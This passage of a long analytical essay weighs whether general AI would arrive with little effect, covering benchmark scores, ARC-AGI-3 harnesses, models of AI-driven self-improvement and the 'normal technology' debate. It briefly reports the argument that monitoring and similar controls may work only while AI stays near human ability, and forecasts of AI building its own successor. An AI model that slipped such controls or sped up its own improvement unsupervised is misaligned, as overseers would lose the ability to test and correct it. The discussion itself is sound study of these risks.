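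The thirty-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is the most useful of these results for judging premise 1. Seven points came from reasoning about new problems, six from hearing and speech, six from mathematics, four each from vision and from reading and writing, two from working memory and one from general knowledge. The mathematics points all came from algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Accurate retrieval, memory storage, speed and plain arithmetic contributed nothing. By this measure, machines became about twice as general in two years, with no improvement in most of what calculators and databases do. So general ability did not grow out of the superhuman recall and calculation that the argument cites, and people's reactions to those abilities could not have shown what effects general ability would have.

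Developers cover the weak points with tools. They connect the model to a search engine or a calculator, and they let it read a very long document instead of remembering what it read last week. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. That warning is fair when comparing a machine's mind with a person's. But the workarounds still matter for how much AI might change society, because a language model that uses a calculator decides which sum to do, a decision that people using calculators had always made themselves.

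### What a score of 57 per cent means

The equal weights are the easiest part of this scoring system to criticise. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether anyone would call a system generally intelligent if it could not keep new information from one session to the next. With equal weights, such a system would lose only ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile rather than the total alone. They also say that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

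People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which gives psychologists a further reason to be interested in totals. Many explain this pattern by a general factor, known as *g*. Researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that the abilities of a range of AI systems rise closely with the amount of computing used to train them.

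This correlation may arise simply because models with more training have learned more of everything, just as a bigger supermarket stocks more kinds of cheese and more kinds of battery. It therefore can't refute Pinker, who says that no single general power exists and told Deutsch that importing the idea of general intelligence from IQ testing was a mistake. However, it still counts against the expectation of slow progress, because it means developers can improve many gadgets at once by training a larger model.

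Another weakness is in what the tests cover. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the ten-part structure is hard to rig because psychologists fixed it before anyone knew which parts a given AI system would pass. But it points out that the tests are broad only in covering many fields, and don't require a skill to transfer to new conditions.

### Games nobody had seen before

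The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 test to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a system that knew a great deal but learned slowly would not qualify. It made 135 simple video games for the test and keeps 110 of them private. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible moves. The games have no instructions, words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

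The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each completed level, it is roughly

(moves a typical successful human needed ÷ moves the AI needed)²

If the human took 10 moves and the AI took 20, the AI gets (10 ÷ 20)² = 25 per cent for the level. If it took 100, it gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a level the AI doesn't finish counts as zero.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. The foundation wrote that, for paradigm-shifting innovation, machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were "still well outside our reach". In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's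 memory.

Astra with OpenAI's memory software used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. Astra's notes show some of how it saved moves. It invented a compact shorthand for each game and used it to record where things were, how they affected one another and what it planned to do next.

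The scoring rule makes the jump look larger than it was. The foundation stops an AI that has used five times the human number of moves on a level, and a level completed just before that point earns only (1 ÷ 5)² = 4 per cent. A model that already finishes levels inefficiently can rise from 4 per cent to 100 by matching human efficiency. The foundation also says people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline comes only from those who finished, which makes Astra's efficiency more impressive, but the average person would not score 100 per cent either.

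ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Solving a new puzzle is far from doing a new job, where people may disagree about the aim and a mistake can offend a customer.

### Did the model learn, or its makers?

The foundation's earlier tests are a reason for caution. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53 per cent on the first version of the puzzles and 3 per cent on the second, which had the same format but required longer chains of reasoning. Models later improved greatly on the second version, but the foundation suspects some of the improvement came from training on similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the puzzles. The test had not given the model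 this information, so the colours were most likely in its training data.

A developer can now produce millions of such puzzles by asking a model to invent them and keeping those whose answers a program can check. It then trains the next model on the solutions. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 were designed to differ from the public ones, which makes it harder to train for them this way, but outsiders cannot inspect everything OpenAI trained Astra on.

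Mitchell made an earlier version of the same complaint. Researchers name a benchmark after the ability they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension", and a model scores well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. News outlets ran headlines saying that computers read better than people, when the computers had only outscored people on one set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using similar new ones to catch such shortcuts.

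Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information it keeps between steps. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one of the researchers' harnesses. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. The people who built the harness evidently supplied much of the intelligence behind the 97.1 per cent score.

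OpenAI's memory software is less open to that objection, because it keeps the model's own reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. Both would help in any long task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) shows an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solving all six levels of a game this way, when no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

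Astra's score depended more on this software than on the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's software and reasoning effort set to "none", against 62.7 per cent at maximum effort under the standard conditions. The Next Web also admits that it spread a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent with the software and Sol's 7.8 per cent without it, when the like-for-like score for Astra was 62.7 per cent.

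The 62.7 per cent is the better figure for comparing models, but I would not dismiss the higher one. Nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by wiping their memory after each move. A harness that only preserves the model's own thoughts makes up for a missing memory, whereas a score achieved with a harness full of hints about the game reflects what its builders know. Employers who use AI at work will also buy the model and the software together.

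Some later claims are harder to assess. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness; the official score is 30.16 per cent. The company has a product to sell, and the foundation does not normally verify scores that people submit for their own harnesses. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor was the first model to reach 100 per cent, and that users were complaining of faults. The improvement was a tenth of a percentage point if the model used OpenAI's own software, but would be very large under the standard conditions.

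### Brilliant and unreliable

Users' complaints about a model with a perfect score show how uneven these systems are. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the September model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Yet the newer GPT-6.2 Astra does not always answer questions about spreadsheets correctly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reports that the new model answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

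That figure sounds worse than it is. If all the questions were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would be right about 91 per cent of the time on a single attempt, because 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.62. Some questions are surely harder than others, though, and the model may get the same ones wrong each time. Even so, nobody would keep a calculator that gave one wrong answer in eleven. Businesses could build calculators and databases into their routines partly because they could trust the answers. A general system with a 9 per cent error rate needs somebody to check its work, and checking can take as long as doing the job.

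Benchmark scores can also rise while usefulness falls. In December, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical respects. He continued to use mainly a competing model that was already two months old. This is one experienced user's opinion, but most benchmarks would not detect the problem he describes.

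These failures give sceptics a reasonable case. In the 2026 Live Science opinion piece *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a researcher with three decades in industry, government and universities argues that today's leading models still lack consistent reasoning, long-term planning and factual consistency, and are unreliable outside their training data. He expects an expensive disappointment, and thinks specialised systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, have the best prospects.

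The complaint about factual consistency fits the zeros that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for made-up answers, though that model is now more than a year old. The complaint about unfamiliar tasks is harder to maintain in such a broad form now that Astra has learned dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed. In 2018, defenders of premise 2 could say that no machine had anything resembling general ability. In December 2026, they have to say that machines' general ability is too unreliable, or their memory too poor, for it to matter, and developers are working to fix both faults.

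## Whether AI that improves AI would make the change sudden

Developers increasingly use AI systems for that repair work, so better systems may help produce even better ones. If each improvement sped up the next, the result would be the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. That would undercut Pinker's expectation that AI will develop incrementally, with time to test and adjust each version. A slow change can be as large as a fast one, so ruling out an explosion would not by itself establish premise 2. But a slower change would give people more time to notice it and respond.

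### Good's argument and its weak step

Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once somebody had built an ultraintelligent machine. His definition implies that the machine could design better machines than people can, since design is one of the intellectual activities at which it surpasses them. The weak step in his argument is the assumption that a chain of machines, each designing a better one, must end in an explosion. A series of improvements can go on forever while the total gain stays small. The philosopher David Chalmers gives an example in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who started the process.

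*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) restates Good's argument as a series of premises that readers can examine separately. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one beyond that level and "AI++" for one vastly beyond it. His first premise is that there will be AI. He argues that the brain is a machine that engineers might in principle copy, and that evolution has already produced human intelligence without foresight.

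His second premise, that AI will lead to AI+, requires people to have built the first AI by an "extendible" method, one they can improve to get more intelligent results. Programming seems to be extendible, since programmers can improve nearly any software. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily refine the method to get greater intelligence.

The third premise, that AI+ will lead to AI++, contains the weak step in Good's argument. Chalmers supports it by assuming that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggested that denying this assumption was perhaps the most promising way to resist the whole argument. Two years later he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who replied in a journal had focused on it.

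If returns did not diminish, the process could be very fast. Chalmers imagines a machine that takes two years to produce a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Each successor does the same at its own higher speed. The generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. As he points out, the laws of physics would stop such a process at some point, but it might go a long way first.

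### A simple model of the feedback

Economists can express the weak step as a single number. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a developer gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

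Let I be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. In the simplest model,

S = I^r

where r measures how well research pays. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the quality of the software. If r is below 1, doubling the effort achieves less than that, and if r is above 1 it achieves more.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month, so I grows at a rate proportional to S. Each doubling of S requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, but twice as much labour is available to do it. Dividing the work by the labour shows how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

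2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

At r = 1.2 this factor is 0.89, so each doubling is quicker than the last. At r = 0.8 it is 1.19, so progress slows even though the research workforce keeps growing. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 7.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 29 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
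| First ten doublings together (about 1,000-fold) | 12 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |
| First twenty together (about a million-fold) | 82 years | 10 years | 4.1 years |

At r = 1.2, an infinite series of doublings would take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months. This is a mathematical singularity, but no real process would complete the series, because there must be a limit to how much work a fixed set of chips can do. The model gives no value for that limit. If it came after three doublings, the explosion would end within a year and a half, with software eight times as good as at the start.

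For a while the three cases look much alike. After two years the software has doubled just over three times at r = 0.8, four times at r = 1 and almost five times at r = 1.2. Real measurements are much noisier, so an observer might not be able to tell the cases apart. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement than went into making it. AI research could cross that threshold before anyone saw progress accelerate, and progress could also be rapid below it.

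### Estimates of r

If progress has been steady, r is roughly the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that quality and effort have each been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1, the borderline between progress speeding up and slowing down.

Other published estimates of software progress give very different values of r. In one from 2026, software improves tenfold a year. With effort still tripling, r would be ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1. Another study found improvement of only 2.5-fold a year in the first stage of training for the largest models, which would make r about 0.8, and 1.5-fold for small models, which would make r about 0.4. These studies don't all measure the same thing, but any of their estimates could reasonably be used as S.

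Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three kinds of AI software: computer vision, language models, and systems that learn by trial and error. Much of the probability was above 1, but the ranges also extended below it. They were also unhappy with their data, because nobody has good measures of research effort or its results. A company could learn more by giving some research teams extra people and others extra computing power, then comparing their progress. That would be expensive, and no company has published such a trial.

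Historical data are also a weak guide to the effect of AI labour, because people did nearly all the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of how much past software improvements sped up later ones, including a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. That speed-up was too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. Any explosion would have to come from the additional labour that AI supplies.

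### Ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the claim depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has given enough reason to accept them. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

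The computer chip is the standard example of research getting harder as a field advances. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that continuing to double the number of components on a chip at the usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Similar patterns appear in farming and medicine. If AI research is like this, each new generation of machines will face a harder problem than the last.

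That makes an explosion harder but does not rule it out, because r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. By this rough measure, r was about 5, even though the research needed for each doubling rose steeply. Chip progress did not become explosive because doubling the components on a chip did not double the number of chip designers. AI could differ in this respect because it can do research.

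A better objection for Thorstad is that software can become more efficient without becoming more intelligent. *Against the singularity hypothesis* is about the growth of general intelligence, whereas S measures how much work the software gets from its chips. A thousandfold increase in S might let a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers without improving the judgment of any of them.

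Past data allow a rough conversion from software efficiency to AI ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of computing power has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of software efficiency does the same. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would then add about 45 points. That is nearly three times the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and its Claude Opus 4.8 of 2026. This would be a lot to absorb in three years, but far less than "a thousand times as intelligent" suggests.

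### Chips and experiments

Pinker quotes Naam on a more practical difficulty. An AI that instantly designs a better processor still has to get it manufactured, and chip factories need energy, specialised equipment and materials from around the world. Naam is right that this would slow an explosion that depended on new hardware, but the difficulty doesn't apply to the simple model, in which the chips stay the same and only the software improves.

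However, software research also needs chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing power for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. If a project takes ten weeks, five for thinking and coding and five for running experiments, an AI that does the thinking and coding instantly will only double the project's speed. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Human work can impose a similar limit, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of that code has become Anthropic's new bottleneck.

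The bottleneck might be less severe than the ten-week example suggests, because a good researcher can choose a more informative experiment, run it on a smaller model or abandon it early. How much this helps is an empirical question, and a 2025 study of whether labour can replace experimental computing power was inconclusive.

Some improvements in training software help large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a better method brings no benefit until a developer has enough computing power to use it. In that case, a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop making progress, however many AI researchers it employed.

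More capable AI also brings in money that developers can use to buy more chips. This second feedback loop could accelerate progress even if software research alone could not, but it is slower because it requires building factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition can also block construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

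### What AI companies report about their own research

By 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. Nearly all of these figures are self-reported, and the companies have products to sell and investors to impress.

Anthropic has released the most data on AI's role in building AI. Its August 2026 risk report said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software and that staff used its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that the average engineer added about eight times as many lines of code to the company's software each day as in 2024. The company also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human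 researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from half the time for models from 2025.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because an AI can write more of them than a job needs. Anthropic staff surveyed for the same model's safety report estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Yet in the August risk report, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, Benzinga reported. The two estimates are compatible if faster coding leaves people waiting for experiments or reviews. The staff may also have overestimated. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

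In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built the "automated research intern" that Altman had promised for September. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the definition of the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result.

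Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily it uses AI. In July it reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This would waste money if the AI didn't help, so the increase is some evidence that it does, but the share could still be modest if it started very small. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that OpenAI's estimate of its agents' workload shows how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

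Outside tests have had less impressive results. METR used a public contest in which programmers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six AI models a version that people had already improved 78 times, and let each spend up to $10,000 trying to improve it further. The models made only small contributions. METR estimated that human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, so $10,000 would have bought about 4 per cent from people. That estimate is very uncertain, and the later improvements were presumably harder to find than the early ones.

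*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that improves AI to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. The robot saves people a lot of work at first, but they still have to climb for the rest. Similarly, AI progress would speed up once, when the AI arrived, and then continue at a pace set by human researchers. For an explosion to be sustained, AI would have to take over harder research each year.

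### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the acceleration of AI research had already become self-sustaining. Because today's AI does only part of the research, they had to ask how much each improvement in AI adds to the research effort. With r at 1 and their estimate of how software efficiency affects the Epoch index, they found that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for the acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

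They then compared this threshold with recent experience. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI had since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as staff believed, and the gain had been spread evenly over the 16 points between that model and Claude Opus 4.8, each point would have raised productivity by 9 per cent (1.09 to the sixteenth power is about 4). That is below the 15 per cent threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Anthropic itself judges that its research is less than twice as fast, which would put the gain per point at 4 per cent at most.

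The result is sensitive to r, though. If software has been improving tenfold a year rather than threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the staff's 9 per cent would be enough. An average over more than a year also hides any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each extra point has been increasing. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Nobody has shown that an explosion is under way, but the calculation gives little assurance about 2028.

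If AI research did accelerate, the effects might be uneven. Today's models do best at work whose results a computer can check, and much of AI research is work of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to such work is more likely in the near term than a general one. AI might then solve famous mathematical problems while making slow progress at running a hospital ward. Some accelerations would also end quickly. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, making fuller use of the chip can at most double the program's speed. But a system that was good only at AI research might discover a method that let later systems learn any job from a few examples, which would make the acceleration general.

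### Forecasts of speed

Some of the people closest to this research expect it to be largely automated within a few years. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is so worried about the pace that he has asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

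These forecasts are about who will do the research, not how fast it will go. An AI could build its own successor and still take as long as people do now if experiments limit the speed of research or r is below 1. Good thought the arrival of such a machine was enough to start an explosion, and many people still read forecasts like Clark's that way.

In a survey that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 8 per cent. Both groups answered before the companies had published most of their evidence about AI research, so they might give higher figures now. A threefold acceleration would be much slower than Chalmers's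 four-year rush to infinity, but a year of progress would take four months, and anyone relying on careful testing between one model and the next would have a third of the time to do it.

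## Whether general AI could arrive with little visible effect

Faster research would give AI companies better systems sooner, but a hospital or a law firm would still have to find uses for them. A machine may therefore reach a given level of ability long before anybody's work changes. Such a delay supports the expectation of a non-event only if the effects also turn out to be small.

### AI as a normal technology

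The best-known case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four stages. Researchers invent new AI methods, such as language models, and developers turn them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and their use spreads more widely. This last stage, diffusion, may require new habits, differently organised companies and new laws. Each stage has its own pace, and they expect diffusion to take decades even if invention becomes arbitrarily fast.

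Safety is one reason people adopt new AI slowly. One study examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution makes sense. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been relying on the doctor's own diagnosis.

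Developers also learn slowly where mistakes can do serious damage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving, but it took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. In many offices, learning is slow because much of what people know about their work isn't written down.

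Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against counting users. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, which made headlines. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. (The two ranges imply that AI made people about a quarter more productive during the hours they used it.)

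A job may survive even if a machine can do its central task. Truck drivers, for example, also inspect their vehicles, secure the freight, deal with paperwork and talk to customers. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic in the United States has since started using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. One rich hospital doesn't show what is happening across the profession, but this one had ample opportunity to replace radiologists with AI.

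Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a non-event, however. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expects a transformation perhaps on the scale of electricity, over decades rather than months or years. His interviewer replied that a change on that scale still sounds fairly abnormal.

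### Forty years of dynamos

Electricity is also their main historical example, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David asked why computers had done so little for productivity. He found that electric dynamos had been just as disappointing for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.

In a nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, with those that needed the most power nearest the engine, regardless of the order of the work. When owners first bought electric motors, many put a big one where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. That saved a little coal but left the work as it was. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of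 the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order the product moved through them. Owners put up different buildings, and managers had to learn by trial and error how to run them. Workers gained more autonomy and needed different training. American manufacturing productivity finally surged in the 1920s.

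Someone who judged electricity by the productivity figures of 1900 would have wrongly called it a non-event. But the example is weaker evidence about AI than it may appear, because historians chose it knowing how it turned out. Many other inventions had little effect in their first decade or their second. Electricity shows that a technology with little early effect can have a huge one later, but it doesn't show that AI will.

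AI may also spread faster than electricity did. A factory owner in 1900 had to tear down a building, whereas most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that availability was never the main difficulty. A firm can buy an AI subscription in an afternoon and still send every document through the same five people for approval, much like a factory that ran its old belts from a new electric motor.

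### The case for abnormal technology

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its members expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome most of the obstacles the essay describes. They also dispute six of the essay's claims.

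The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, whereas the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one survey 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Another survey reported that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Because a language model is general and works in ordinary language, people can consult it as they would an assistant. The group adds that only a few adopters matter for its scenario: AI companies, governments and armed forces.

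Those percentages count everyone who uses AI at all, which is the measure Narayanan and Kapoor warned about. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a bad measure too, since a government official could take a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. That is a fair point about influence, but it is less convincing about productivity, because a tool that people use for ten minutes a week can save them only a little time unless those ten minutes are unusually important.

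The group treats the supposed limits on how fast a system can learn as a question of how much experience it needs. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so no law of nature requires the learning to take two decades. Moravec's paradox suggests a partial explanation for their speed, since teenagers already have eyesight, balance and a sense of how objects move. Still, nobody has shown that machines must always need more practice than people.

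Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, since intelligence has no single scale. They predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project answers that size has no single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. It grants that some events are too random to forecast well but sees no reason for the limit to fall exactly at human ability. The best forecasters of 1980 would have seemed like the limit too, but later methods beat them.

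The remaining three disputes are about how to prepare. The group thinks monitoring and similar controls will work only while AI stays near human ability. It denies that policymakers can discount a danger because it is speculative, noting that in early March 2020 some people thought a global COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about. It also argues that a crisis fifty years away would deserve some preparation now. These points don't show that AI will spread quickly, but they are reasons to prepare even if it spreads slowly.

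### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 both sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within ten years, the result would not be normal at all. Today, when a machine takes over part of someone's work, the person can usually move to other tasks, but a strong AGI could take on those tasks too, and do them better.

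The two sides disagree about how anyone could build general AI. The AI Futures Project expects it to come out of AI companies' own research, and in late 2025 three of its members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI systems would have to interact with the real world for a long time, at the real world's pace. Both sides thought that early 2029 would probably look much like 2025, and that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably.

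Their shared expectation that AI would not be able to make scientific discoveries independently by early 2029 may already have been too cautious. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Mondaq's *Special Edition* notes that the proof still has to survive peer review. If it does, AI will have settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics without any obvious effect on most people's working week, which would be an example of both rapid progress and slow diffusion.

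Narayanan and Kapoor have since made the conditions of their thesis more explicit. In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research group for people who take both AI's power and its bottlenecks seriously. The three researchers don't treat the bottlenecks as permanent. For example, if AI discovers drugs faster than anyone can test them, they want to know whether the tests can safely be made quicker.

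Kapoor and Narayanan also limit the argument in a way that matters for premise 4. In a May 2026 essay for their newsletter, they point out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A bank may need years to rebuild its procedures around AI, but a thief can start using the same model immediately. Misuse could therefore spread quickly even if organisations adopt AI slowly.

### Thresholds that passed quietly

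For decades many people expected the Turing test to be a turning point. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if it could pass for human in a written conversation. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version with students and online volunteers as judges. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. A judge who couldn't tell would pick the machine as the person half the time.

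When GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, was told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human in 73 per cent of its conversations, more often than they picked the real people. Without those instructions, they picked it in 36 per cent. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23 per cent.

Hardly anything happened after language models arguably passed the Turing test. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that researchers had cared about the test because they assumed any machine able to pass it could also do many complicated jobs. Language models only weakly met that expectation, so the test lost its importance. To pass, a machine has to imitate a person well in a five-minute chat with a stranger, which is far from what an employer needs. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can reach a famous threshold without consequences, but we can infer little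 from it about what would follow if a machine really could do those jobs.

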